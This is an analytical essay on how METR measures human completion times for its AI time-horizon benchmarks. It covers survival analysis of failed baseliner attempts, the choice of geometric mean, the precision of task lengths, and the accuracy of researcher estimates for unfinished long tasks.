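The pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 deals with the timing problem by giving each participant eight hours of "active human time". It also uses a fixed task, so participants can't hold back the work they would rather do with AI. But it compares people using one model with people using another, so it doesn't provide the unaided human time needed to calculate a time horizon.

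METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay to get people to comply with a ban on AI. Both are difficult for the long tasks that its suites now need. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000 at $150 an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners' success rates on longer tasks were often below 50%. At such rates, each usable completion time would cost more than $50,000.

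## What does leaving out failed attempts do to the measured time?

Leaving out failed attempts makes the measured time too short, because many of the people who didn't finish would have taken longer than those who did. Models' time horizons then come out too short as well. The error is small when nearly everyone succeeds, but it can be large when most people fail, which happens mainly on long tasks.

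### How many attempts fail

Kwa and colleagues report in their main text that 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, or 51%. An appendix gives the same 286 successes, but out of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks alone, or 62%. The other hundred or so attempts may be from RE-Bench, whose tasks had no target score and so couldn't be passed or failed in the same sense. Some of the HCAST attempts not counted as successes may not have been failures either, because the researchers also screened out attempts with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools. The failure rate on HCAST was probably between a third and a half.

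On the SWAA tasks, where all but 13 of the 249 attempts succeeded, dropping the failures makes almost no difference.

The HCAST figure combines short tasks, which most people finish, with longer tasks, which often fewer than half of people finish. According to Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts, so the measured length of a long task may depend on one or two people who finished it.

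### Why METR leaves them out

Kwa and colleagues give a practical reason and a principled one. The practical reason is that they had too few attempts per task to estimate what share of people would finish within one hour, two hours and so on. With four attempts, the measured share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If half of all suitable people would finish a task within four hours, METR would need about 25 attempts to have a two-in-three chance of measuring that share to within ten percentage points. For 97 HCAST tasks, that would be more than 2,400 attempts.

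This is a good reason not to draw a separate curve for every task, but an analysis can still account for the failures. If people's times vary by about the same factor on every task, the only unknown for each task is its typical time, and a few attempts are enough for a rough estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) relies on that assumption to estimate how much baseliners' times vary. It also lists accounting for failed attempts among the reasonable changes that were too big to try in that analysis.

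The principled argument for leaving out failed attempts is that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to models. Kwa and colleagues thought this was true of a substantial fraction of the failures. Some people lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly interruption or boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or move on to another task. If a security specialist gives up on a machine learning task after five hours, that shows very little about how long a machine learning engineer would need.

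The HCAST paper, in a passage Witkin quotes, also defends the filter on the grounds that people in real jobs mostly take on tasks that they and their employer are confident they can complete. When a manager asks how long a job takes, the answer usually assumes that the person doing it will finish.

Models also give up on tasks. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, they found that the model had abandoned the task partway through in eight of 31 runs by a version of GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by o1, and had submitted either a nonsensical answer or one it hadn't checked. METR counts these runs as failures, but it leaves a person's attempt out of the data if they submit an unchecked wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues accept that the bias is worse if people and models fail for the same reasons, for example because a task requires guesswork.

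### How the bias arises

The simplest cause is that slow people stop before they finish. Suppose two people try a task. One finishes in two hours, and the other would need eight hours but quits after four. METR's method gives a task length of two hours. If both had finished, the geometric mean would have been √(2 × 8), or four hours. The four hours the slower person spent have no effect on the result.

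As tasks get harder, the people who finish are also increasingly the faster ones. Suppose one person works at a typical speed, another works twice as fast and a third works half as fast. They all stop after eight hours, the most that METR paid for.

| Time a typical person needs | Times all three would need | Who finishes | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1, 2 and 4 hours | Everyone | 2 hours |
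| 6 hours | 3, 6 and 12 hours | The fast and typical workers | 4.2 hours |
| 12 hours | 6, 12 and 24 hours | Only the fast worker | 6 hours |
| 20 hours | 10, 20 and 40 hours | Nobody | None |

Each person needs six times as long for the 12-hour task as for the two-hour one, but the recorded lengths differ only by a factor of three. This is because METR would count all three people's times on the short task and only the best person's time on the long one. The 20-hour task has no successful attempt, so METR would have to estimate its length.

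Some people wouldn't finish a hard task however long they had. This makes the successful group even more select, but leaving these people out is less clearly a mistake, because METR wants to time people who have the necessary skills.

Lucky guesses also shorten the recorded time. Suppose six people try a task that takes an hour to do properly. Two do it properly, in 60 minutes each. The other four guess after 15 minutes, and one of them is right. METR's method drops the three wrong guesses and takes the geometric mean of 15, 60 and 60 minutes, which is 38 minutes. The four guessers spent a total of an hour to get one correct answer, but the method counts only 15 minutes of it.

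For the SWAA collection, METR removed failed attempts and also the five questions that more than one employee got wrong. Removing those questions probably had the opposite effect, slightly lengthening models' horizons, because questions that several skilled people get wrong are likely to be hard for models too, and dropping them would raise the models' success rates. The effect matters only for the oldest models, such as GPT-2. One of the paper's main authors argued in a January 2026 note for METR that the long-run trend would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon were half a second or three seconds.

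### Treating a failure as a minimum time

If someone works for four hours without finishing, we know only that their completion time is more than four hours. Statisticians call this a *right-censored time*. The methods for handling such times are called *survival analysis* because medical researchers use them when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Averaging only the survival times of patients who had died would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

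To apply the method to baselining, let F(t) be the probability that a person finishes a task within time t. The corresponding density, f(t), is the slope of F at that point, and is high where many people's finishing times lie close together. A success at time t contributes f(t) to the calculation. A failure at time c contributes 1 − F(c), the probability of needing longer than c. Multiplying all the contributions gives the *likelihood*:

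L = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × [1 − F(c₁)] × [1 − F(c₂)] × …

A high likelihood means the assumed distribution of times fits the observed results well. The researcher tries different typical times for the task and keeps the one with the highest likelihood.

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after two and three hours, and two give up, after four and six hours. METR usually takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, which here is √(2 × 3), or about 2.45 hours.

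Survival analysis also needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners' times roughly follow a *log-normal distribution*, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.78, as METR estimates, about two thirds of people take between 1/2.2 and 2.2 times the typical time, m. Half of all people would finish within m, which in a log-normal distribution is also the geometric mean.

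For any time x, let z = (ln x − ln m) / 0.78. This is the distance between x and the typical time, measured in units of the spread. The two kinds of contribution are then:

- Success at time t: f(t) = e^(−z²/2) / (0.78 × t × √(2π))
- Failure at time c: 1 − F(c) = 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z

Here are the results for three possible typical times:

| Typical time | f(2) | f(3) | 1 − F(4) | 1 − F(6) | Likelihood |
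|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 hours | 0.247 | 0.165 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.0014 |
| 4.7 hours | 0.140 | 0.144 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.0044 |
| 8 hours | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.0021 |

A typical time of 2.45 hours fits the two successes best, but it makes the two failures surprising, because only 26% of people would need more than four hours and only 13% more than six. A typical time of eight hours would explain the failures, but then it would be surprising for two people out of four to finish within three hours. The likelihood of all four results is highest at a typical time of about 4.7 hours, nearly double the usual figure of 2.45.

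The calculation in effect assigns a completion time of about eight hours to the person who stopped after four, and about ten hours to the person who stopped after six. The geometric mean of 2, 3, 8 and 10 hours is 4.7 hours.

The method also does well on the earlier example, in which one person finished in two hours and the other, who would have needed eight, quit after four. Without using the eight-hour figure, it gives 3.8 hours, close to the four hours that would have been recorded if both had finished.

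Four attempts still give only a rough estimate. In the example with four people, a 95% confidence interval for the typical time runs from about two hours to about 11, so it doesn't rule out 2.45 hours. The method is more useful across a whole suite, because random errors in the lengths of different tasks partly cancel out, but ignoring failures shortens the times on task after task, and adding more tasks doesn't correct that.

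The January note for METR accepts that survival analysis, which accounts for failed attempts, would increase the measured task lengths. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens models' horizons.

### Why long tasks are affected most

The log-normal distribution also gives an idea of how the bias depends on the success rate. Suppose that everyone stops at the same time limit, and that the only reason people fail is that they are too slow. With a spread of 0.78, the recorded lengths would be:

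| Share of people who finish | Recorded length as a share of the true length |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 30% | 40% |

A ten-minute task that 95% of people finish would therefore have a recorded length of 9.2 minutes, while a ten-hour task that half of them finish would have a recorded length of 5.4 hours. The long task is 60 times as long as the short one, but its recorded length would be only 35 times as long.

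These figures are only a guide, because real baseliners stop at different times and for different reasons. But they show why the filter can distort the trend as well as the horizons. The best models' horizons lie among the long tasks, where the recorded lengths are furthest below the true ones, so the filter understates the newest models' horizons most. Kwa and colleagues likewise say they may be underestimating the pace of improvement, because they are less confident in the lengths of their longer tasks and think these may be underestimates.

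This adds to the distortion from reading time, which lengthens the short tasks and so also makes progress look slower.

The recorded times could still be too long in Witkin's sense, even though the filter removes many of the longest ones. Suppose a specialist would need two hours for a task. One baseliner without the specialist's background finishes in four hours, and another would need nine but gives up. The recorded time is four hours, which overstates how long the specialist would take and understates how long the two baseliners would take on average. The filter's bias is therefore clearest when the times are used to estimate how long METR's own pool of people would take.

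### When the survival method goes wrong

Survival analysis assumes that stopping is unrelated to how much longer a person would have needed. For example, people who stop at four hours must have about as much work left, on average, as those who continue. This assumption is reasonable when an attempt ends because the eight paid hours have run out, since that limit applies to everyone, however close they are to a solution.

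It is much less reasonable when people decide for themselves when to quit. Someone who can see that they are far from a solution has more reason to quit than someone who is nearly done, and METR's pay scheme strengthened that reason. According to Witkin's account of the HCAST paper, the bonus for success was half the hourly rate times the average time all baseliners spent on the task. Slow and fast workers would get the same bonus, so someone who expected to take twice as long would expect half as much bonus per hour.

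The survival estimate is still too low if the people who quit were unusually far from finishing. In the example with four people, the estimate of 4.7 hours corresponds to the two who stopped needing about eight and ten hours. If they had needed 12 and 18 hours instead, the geometric mean of all four times would be six hours.

Missing expertise causes the opposite error. A log-normal distribution implies that everyone would eventually finish, but someone who doesn't know the field might never solve the task. Survival analysis treats this person as a slow but qualified worker, which raises the estimated completion time. METR wants to know how long people with the relevant skills take, so it would be better to leave that attempt out.

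Wrong answers are a separate problem. Someone who submits a wrong answer after an hour stops because they think they are done. They hadn't solved the task within the hour, but treating this as an ordinary censored time also assumes that they had as much work left as anyone still working then. They might have needed only five more minutes to fix a small mistake. On tasks with partial scores, a person can also fail by falling just short of the target after doing nearly all the work. In these cases, the survival estimate would be too long.

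SWAA's fill-in-the-blank questions mostly avoid this problem, because people could try again and an early mistake only added to their recorded time.

Survival analysis also does little to correct for lucky guesses. In the earlier example, three people guessed wrong after 15 minutes, one guessed right, and two did the task properly in an hour. Counting the wrong guesses as censored times raises the task length from 38 minutes to only 43. Each wrong guess shows that the person needed more than 15 minutes, which was likely anyway, and the lucky guess still counts as a 15-minute solution.

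METR estimated the spread of 0.78 from successful attempts. If the slowest people tend to drop out, the remaining times will be more alike than if everyone had finished, and 0.78 is probably too small. With a spread of 1, the estimate for the four-person example would be 5.2 hours.

### What the reasons for stopping would add

The best way to treat a failure depends on why the person stopped. In the four-person example, where METR's method gives 2.45 hours, different reasons lead to quite different task lengths:

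| What happened to the two people who failed | Task length |
|---|---|
| Both lacked the expertise, so neither attempt counts | 2.45 hours |
| Only the person who stopped after six hours lacked the expertise | 3.5 hours |
| Only the person who stopped after four hours lacked the expertise | 3.9 hours |
| Both were qualified and stopped for reasons unrelated to their progress | 4.7 hours |
| Both were qualified and quit because they would have needed 12 and 18 hours | 6 hours |

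The true length lies between 2.45 and 4.7 hours if some of the failures are informative and others aren't. This plausibly describes METR's data, since Kwa and colleagues thought that many failures, but not all, were irrelevant to models. Wrong answers from people who had nearly finished would also put the true length below the survival estimate. But the true length could be higher than 4.7 hours if most people quit because they could see how much work was left, as in the last row.

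Reviewers could use the recordings METR already has to sort the failed attempts by whether the person ran out of paid time, submitted a wrong answer, didn't know the field or chose to leave. METR could then include the first group in a survival analysis without adjustment, leave out the people who didn't know the field, and estimate from the recordings how much work remained for those who submitted a wrong answer.

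The recordings are less helpful for people who chose to leave, because someone who is bored and someone who is stuck can look much the same on screen. In future rounds, METR could ask people why they are stopping and how much longer they think they would need, though their guesses might be poor, particularly if they are stuck. It would be more reliable, but more expensive, to choose some of these people at random and pay them enough to carry on. METR could then check whether someone who wanted to stop after four hours needs about four more, as the survival estimate assumes, or much longer.

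## How are the successful times combined, and how precise is the result?

After excluding failed attempts, METR usually has a few completion times for each task, and they often differ a lot. It combines them into a single task length. The kind of average it uses affects the level of every model's time horizon, and the number of completion times for a task limits how reliable that task's length is.

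### Four ways to summarize three times

Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours.

| Summary | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3 h 40 min | How many hours per person would an employer pay for if many people did the task? |
| Median | 2 h | By what time have half of the people finished? |
| Geometric mean | 2 h 31 min | What is the typical time, if taking twice as long counts as much as taking half as long? |
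| Fastest time | 1 h | How quickly can the best of these three people do it? |

The arithmetic mean is the right figure for a budget. A company that gave the task to 30 people like these would pay for 110 hours, or 3 hours 40 minutes per person. But the slowest person strongly affects the mean. If that person had taken 16 hours, the mean would have been 6 hours 20 minutes.

The median of one, two and eight hours is two hours, and it would still be two hours if the slowest person had taken 80. This makes the median resistant to outliers, but it also discards most of the information in a small sample. Times of 1:50, 2:00 and 2:10 have the same median, even though they are much closer together.

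The geometric mean uses every time and gives equal weight to equal ratios, so doubling any one of the three times raises it by 26%. Doubling the one-hour time raises the arithmetic mean by 9%, while doubling the eight-hour time raises it by 73%.

A different drawback of the fastest time is that it falls as more people try the task. If times vary as much as METR estimates, the faster of two people typically takes about 64% of the typical time, and the fastest of four about 45%. A task would therefore look shorter just because METR had paid more people to do it. Kwa and colleagues tried both the fastest and the slowest time as robustness checks, using only tasks with at least two successful attempts, and found their results largely unchanged.

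### Why METR averages the logarithms

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted models' performance better than the arithmetic mean did. They attribute this to the roughly log-normal distribution of baseliners' times, in which a few very slow people pull the arithmetic mean well above the time most people need.

The geometric mean also suits the curve that METR fits, which gives an agent's chance of success as a function of log t, the logarithm of the task length. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the individual times, so if one baseliner takes twice the typical time and another takes half of it, their geometric mean is the typical time.

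For log-normal times, the gap between the two means depends only on the spread. A person's time can be written as m × e^(σZ), where m is the typical time, σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, and Z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The arithmetic mean is m times the average value of e^(σZ). To find that average, multiply e^(σz) by the height of the bell curve at z, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and add up the results over all values of z. The combined exponent is:

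σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The last term describes the same bell curve moved along by σ, and its total area is still 1. What remains is the factor e^(σ²/2), so:

arithmetic mean = geometric mean × e^(σ²/2)

With METR's estimate of 0.78 for σ, the factor is e^0.304, or about 1.36.

Anyone who reads a time horizon as an amount of labor will underestimate the labor needed. If a company gives many different people tasks with a METR length of one hour, it should expect to pay for about 1 hour 20 minutes of work per task, because some people will take much longer than an hour.

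In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors put the difference at about 25%, which looks inconsistent with 36%. The small number of attempts explains most of the gap. A single time is its own arithmetic mean and its own geometric mean, so the two can't differ, and in small samples they differ less than in the whole population. For n successful times, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by an average factor of e^((σ²/2) × (1 − 1/n)):

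| Successful times | Average ratio of arithmetic to geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.26 |
| Very many | 1.36 |

The table suggests another reason to prefer the geometric mean. Short tasks tend to have more successes than long ones. Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the estimated time for a short task with four successes by about 26%, but wouldn't change the estimate for a long task with only one. This would slightly compress the scale at the top and make progress look a little slower, only because the tasks had different numbers of successes.

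### A precedent in usability testing

Researchers who test software and websites have the same problem. They time people on set tasks, usually with small samples, and a few people take much longer than the rest. *Average Task Times in Usability Tests* (Sauro and Lewis, 2010) examined which average to report.

Sauro and Lewis had data on 61 tasks that large numbers of people had done, so they knew roughly the center of each task's distribution of times. They then simulated small tests and checked how close each kind of average came to that center. The geometric mean had 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median, which practitioners often reported. Three other averages did worse than the median: the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme times; the Winsorized mean, which replaces them with less extreme ones; and the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the times.

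For three log-normally distributed completion times, the geometric mean has about 14% less random error than the median on a log scale, because the median uses only the middle value.

This is useful independent support, since Sauro and Lewis had no stake in how anyone measures AI. But a usability test measures how well a product works for its users, so the researcher wants to know the typical user's time. METR uses the time to predict whether a model will succeed, and the best estimate of a typical person's time may not be the best predictor of that. METR's own comparison with models' performance is therefore still necessary.

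METR also has much less data than Sauro and Lewis had for checking the shape of the distribution, since nobody has paid a hundred people to do the same eight-hour programming task. The qualification tasks that new baseliners attempt may come closest to such large samples, and METR could use them to check whether its times are log-normal.

A Weibull distribution is a plausible alternative to the log-normal. Rummel (2017) could fit a three-parameter Weibull to the completion times for 98.6% of 144 usability tasks. One of the three parameters is a minimum completion time, which would make sense for METR's shortest HCAST tasks because everyone has to read the instructions. With only a few times per task, however, it would be hard to tell the two distributions apart.

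### How much baseliners' times vary

In its March 2026 analysis, METR estimated the spread with a simple model:

measured time = true task length × random factor

The random factor is log-normal and independent for each attempt, with the same spread on every task. Nobody knows a task's true length, so METR used the geometric mean of the successful times instead. The differences between the times of people who did the same task then show how large the random factor usually is. A task with only one success contributes nothing to this calculation, because its only time is also its mean.

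The natural logarithm of the time had a standard deviation of 0.78. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center, so 80% of times fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or about 2.7, of the true length. METR rounds this up to three. If the true length is one hour, 80% of attempts take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes.

Two people doing the same task differ by even more, because both times vary. With a spread of 0.78, the slower of two successful baseliners takes more than twice as long as the faster in about half of pairs, and more than three times as long in about a third.

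To check the model, METR compared the observed times with those a log-normal distribution would produce and called the match passable. It also found no clear sign that the spread changed systematically from task to task, for example by growing with task length.

The similar spread of successful times on short and long tasks doesn't show that people's true times vary equally on both. On long tasks, often fewer than half of attempts succeed, and leaving out the failures should make the remaining times more alike. If the slower half of people never finished, the spread among the others would be about 0.47 instead of 0.78. The similar spread could therefore mean that people drop out for reasons other than slowness, or that their true times vary more on long tasks and leaving out the failures hides this. Few long tasks have the several successes needed to tell which.

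### How precision improves with more attempts

When METR averages several independent times, their errors partly cancel. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that remains, shrinks with the square root of the number of successes:

standard error of log task length = 0.78 / √n

Here n is the number of successful attempts. For a task with a measured length of one hour, the formula gives these ranges for the true length:

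| Successes | Standard error | 80% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 22 min to 2 h 43 min | 13 min to 4 h 37 min |
| 2 | 0.55 | 30 min to 2 h 2 min | 20 min to 2 h 57 min |
| 4 | 0.39 | 36 min to 1 h 39 min | 28 min to 2 h 9 min |

Published task lengths such as 56 minutes are less precise than they look. Even with four successful attempts, a task listed as one hour could easily be a 40-minute or 90-minute task.

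TH1 had 286 successful attempts at the 76 HCAST tasks with measured times, an average of a little under four per task. Dividing by all 97 HCAST tasks, including those with no usable success, gives about three, the figure Witkin uses. METR treated the SWAA times as exact in the March analysis because it had measured them differently and they made almost no difference to the results it was studying.

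The average number of successes makes the data look more precise than they are, because successes are unevenly distributed. Two tasks with one and seven successes also average four, but the 95% range for the task with one success runs from its measured length divided by 4.6 to its measured length multiplied by 4.6. At least a few tasks must have only one success, because Kwa and colleagues restricted their fastest-time check to tasks with two or more.

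The ranges in the table rely on a spread taken from other tasks. Usability researchers often calculate the spread from the times for one task alone. Sauro's *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times* gives an example with six completion times between 45 and 135 seconds. The average is 68 seconds, with a 95% interval from 46 to 101. This interval is fairly narrow for six people, partly because their times vary about half as much on a logarithmic scale as those of METR's baseliners.

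With three people, the same method gives an interval too wide to be useful. For times of one, two and eight hours, the 95% interval runs from 11 minutes to 35 hours. If we assume instead that this task has the same spread as the others, the interval runs from about one hour to six. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that all tasks have the same spread. If some tasks depend on a sudden insight and others on steady work, completion times for the first kind probably vary more, and the table would overstate the precision of those times.

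Collecting more times is an expensive way to improve precision, because halving the error takes four times as many successes. Going from four successes to 16 would narrow the 95% range from a factor of 2.15 in each direction to a factor of 1.47. On an eight-hour task where half of attempts fail, the extra 12 successes would take about 24 attempts. If each attempt lasted eight hours and cost $60 an hour, as TH1's baselining seems to have, the total would be about $11,500 for one task.

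The money might be better spent on timing more tasks. Tasks that take people equally long differ greatly in how hard they are for models, and 16 successes on one task provide no information about the others. This is a reasonable defense of METR's small samples if the errors are random.

### Noise at the top of the scale

A task can rank among the longest because it really is long or because the few people who did it happened to be slow. Random errors therefore don't cancel when someone picks out the longest tasks.

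Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that truly take two hours and three that truly take six, with one successful time for each. About 8% of attempts take more than three times the true length, so on average two or three of the two-hour tasks would be measured at more than six hours. One or two of the six-hour tasks would be too. Most of the tasks measured at more than six hours would therefore really take two.

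More attempts make the measurement more precise. With four successes per task, only about one two-hour task in 400 would be measured at more than six hours.

METR concluded from this kind of reasoning that most of its longest task lengths are probably too high. Kwa and colleagues had suggested that the lengths of long tasks may be too low, because METR leaves out the people who didn't finish. Both effects can occur on the same task. If one person out of four finishes, the result is noisy because it depends on a single time, and likely too short because the other three might have needed longer. Which effect is larger depends on how many people succeeded and why the others stopped.

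METR has no measured times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, so averaging baseliners' times can't make the lengths of those tasks more precise. METR relies instead on researchers' estimates, which are noisier than the time from a single attempt.

### Errors that more attempts don't reduce

The square-root rule applies only to differences that are as likely to lengthen a time as to shorten it. *Selection bias* shifts the result in the same direction no matter how many people METR pays.

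In the earlier example of a ten-hour task that only the faster half of people finish, the recorded length is about 5.4 hours. If METR has four successes, the measured length will fall between about four and 7.3 hours in 80% of cases. With 100 successes, that range narrows to between 5.1 and 5.7 hours. The extra attempts make the measurement more consistent but don't bring it closer to ten hours, so an interval based on the square-root rule would make an estimate that is too low look precise.

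Averaging more baseliners' times does not remove an effect that all of them share. If every baseliner lacks context that an employee would have, the average of a thousand baseliners' times still includes the time they spend acquiring it.

To correct for selection, METR needs to use the failed attempts it already has on record. Survival analysis does this in full, but Rummel found a shortcut for tasks that more than 60% of people complete. Dividing the geometric mean of the successful times by the completion rate gives a good approximation to the median time for everyone. Rummel calls this median the task's "half-life", the time by which half of the people can be expected to have solved it.

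Rummel derived the rule from Weibull distributions, but it also works well for log-normal ones. If 80% of people finish before a fixed time limit, METR's method gives about 76% of the true length, and dividing by 0.8 raises that to 95%. In the earlier example, where two people succeeded after two and three hours and two gave up, the rule gives 2.45 ÷ 0.5, or 4.9 hours, compared with 4.7 from survival analysis. That close match is partly luck, because a 50% completion rate is outside the range Rummel recommends.

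METR has made this kind of correction to other organizations' benchmarks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for OSWorld, a benchmark in which people and models operate a desktop computer. People had succeeded on 72% of the tasks, so METR divided all the human times by 0.72, which made them 38% longer. METR didn't correct the times for its own suite, arguing that many baseliners had failed for reasons that don't apply to models.

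Applying the shortcut to each HCAST task separately would also add noise, because four attempts give only a rough idea of the completion rate. If 75% of suitable people would finish a task, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least two out of four will fail. METR would then divide by 0.5 or less instead of 0.75, making the correction at least 50% too large. Using the average completion rate for tasks of similar length would make the correction less noisy, but would assume that those tasks were equally hard to finish.

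## Where do the times come from when nobody has finished the task?

When a task has no usable successful attempt, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take. According to METR's March analysis, this happens either because nobody tried the task (METR didn't offer it to baseliners, or none of them chose it) or because people tried and nobody succeeded. METR uses this *researcher estimate* as the task length, just as it would use a measured time.

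How far to trust the estimate depends on why nobody finished the task. A task nobody has tried could be easy or hard. If several qualified people worked on it for hours without finishing, it is probably long, unless the instructions were confusing.

### How many lengths are estimates

In TH1, 21 of the 170 tasks had estimated lengths, about 12%. All of them came from HCAST, where they made up more than a fifth of the tasks. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks, as METR reported when it released TH1.1:

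| Tasks of eight hours or more | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 31 |
| Measured | 6 | 5 |
| Estimated | 8 | 26 |
| Share estimated | 57% | 84% |

METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, but the number with measured human times did not increase. This is partly because METR paid people for only eight hours per attempt, so a task that takes a typical person 15 hours was unlikely to get a measured time.

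Even the five measured tasks may not have been measured in the usual sense, because they may be TH1.1's five RE-Bench tasks, whose eight-hour length METR set in advance. If so, every length above eight hours in TH1.1 is an estimate. The TH1 figures don't quite fit this reading, since that suite had seven RE-Bench tasks but only six measured long tasks.

### What an estimate rests on

Often someone has finished the task, but not under baseline conditions. METR's results page lists completion times from its quality checks as one substitute for a baseline. Expert opinion is another. Many of METR's tasks belong to families of related problems, so a researcher can also start from the measured time for a similar task.

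A quality-check time can be too short or too long. A tester who knows how the task was built will probably finish sooner than a baseliner would, but a tester who is looking for faults in the instructions has less reason to hurry.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no baseliner ever completed. The contributor, who wrote the task, had to recruit and manage a playtester, someone who tries the task before METR uses it. By the contributor's account, METR based its time estimate mainly on the hours the playtester had reported, along with the fact that baseliners had failed.

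METR paid both the contributor and the playtester more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusted the playtester and reported honestly, but pointed out that other contractors had a financial reason to exaggerate. Inflated hours would make tasks look longer and raise the horizons of models that complete them, unless METR adjusted for this when it set the estimate.

The task also had an easy version, estimated at 18 hours in METR's data, and a hard version, estimated at 10. The order is clearly wrong, but such reversals are expected with estimates as noisy as METR's, though the contributor took this one as a reason to distrust them. If the hard version really took twice as long, and the errors in the two estimates were independent and as large as METR finds on average, the estimates would be in the wrong order about a third of the time.

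### How accurate the estimates are

For some tasks, METR made an estimate first and got successful baseline attempts later. It used these tasks to measure the error in its estimates, treating the baseliners' times as correct. The natural logarithm of the error had a standard deviation of 1.05, which means that 80% of estimates fall within about a factor of four of the true length. For a single successful attempt, the standard deviation was 0.78.

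For a task listed at 16 hours, these spreads give the following ranges for the true length:

| Basis for the 16 hours | 80% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher estimate | 4 to 61 hours | 2 to 125 hours |
| One successful attempt | 6 to 43 hours | 3.5 to 74 hours |
| Two successful attempts | 8 to 32 hours | 5.4 to 47 hours |

So a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take half a day's work or more than a week's. The estimates are still useful, though. Precision is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, and (1.05 / 0.78)² is about 1.8, so one successful attempt provides a little less precision than two independent estimates. An estimate also costs far less than a successful eight-hour attempt.

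The baseliners' times are noisy too, and the 1.05 spread may include some of that noise. If METR didn't subtract it, the estimates are somewhat more accurate than the 1.05 suggests. Subtracting it would lower the spread only to 0.97 if each task had four successful attempts, but to 0.70 if each had one. At 0.70, an estimate would be slightly more accurate than a single attempt.

METR uses an estimate only if it has no baseline time, but the two could be combined. If a researcher estimates 16 hours and the only successful baseliner takes eight, METR's method gives eight hours. Weighting each figure by its precision gives about 10 hours, and reduces the spread from 0.78 to 0.63 if the errors are independent. This would improve the times for tasks with only one success and take little extra work, because METR already has some of the estimates.

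### The check covers only finished tasks

METR can compare an estimate with a baseline only if someone finished the task, in which case it no longer needs the estimate. The figure of 1.05 comes from these tasks, so it may not apply to tasks that nobody completed.

The check can also mislead researchers about whether estimates are too high or too low. Suppose a researcher estimates eight hours for each of three tasks, but a typical person would need two, eight and 32 hours respectively. The estimates are right on average, since the geometric mean of 2, 8 and 32 is 8. Now suppose baseliners stop after eight hours and their times vary as much as METR finds. Almost everyone finishes the first task, about half finish the second, and about one in 25 finish the third.

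The third task will probably have no successful attempt, so it drops out of the comparison. The first would have a recorded length of about 1.9 hours. The second's would be about 4.3 hours, because METR averages only the faster half of the attempts. Compared with those two lengths, the estimates look nearly three times too high. If METR responded by lowering all its estimates, it would list the 32-hour task at about three hours.

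With an eight-hour limit, METR can generally discover that a task is shorter than the researcher thought, but rarely that it is much longer. The estimates for unfinished tasks are still not necessarily too low, because payments based on reported hours could have inflated them, and so could noise, which is why METR thinks most of its longest task lengths are too high.

Failed attempts provide some evidence about how long unfinished tasks take. Suppose a researcher estimates that a task takes ten hours, and three qualified people then work on it for eight hours each without finishing. All three would fail only about 23% of the time if a typical person needed ten hours, compared with about 80% of the time if a typical person needed 25.

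Combining the original ten-hour estimate with the three failures, using METR's figures for the spread of each, gives about 25 hours. A single failure would raise the estimate to about 17 hours. These increases are too large if people failed because they lacked the skills or got bored. They would also be wrong if the researcher had already taken the failures into account, as METR apparently did for the contributor's task.

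### Do estimated and measured tasks give different results?

After reproducing METR's main results, the HCAST contributor removed every task with an estimated length and fitted the trend again. The trend barely changed, although the contributor had expected the estimates to matter a great deal. With or without those tasks, extending the whole trend gave a date before 2030 for AI systems doing month-long tasks, and extending the trend since GPT-4o gave a date before 2028.

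The contributor offered two tentative explanations. METR may have been good at removing bias from its estimates, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model ever completed them. In the second case, errors in the estimated lengths would hardly affect the fitted curves.

The logistic formula shows why. Here are the predicted chances of success on a task listed at 16 hours, with β set to 1, and what they would be if the task really took half or twice as long:

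| Model's 50% horizon | True length 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 12 hours | 60% | 43% | 27% |

A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to fail at any of these lengths, so its failure fits the curve about equally well whichever length is right. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, how surprising a success or failure is depends heavily on the length.

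The best horizons were still under two hours when the contributor did this analysis and warned that the estimates might matter more for later models. The estimates did matter more within about a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the number literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times.

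The contributor also said that the two kinds of length could together make progress look too fast. Baselining tends to make the easier tasks look too short, while payments tied to reported hours may make the harder ones look too long. Both errors would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks.

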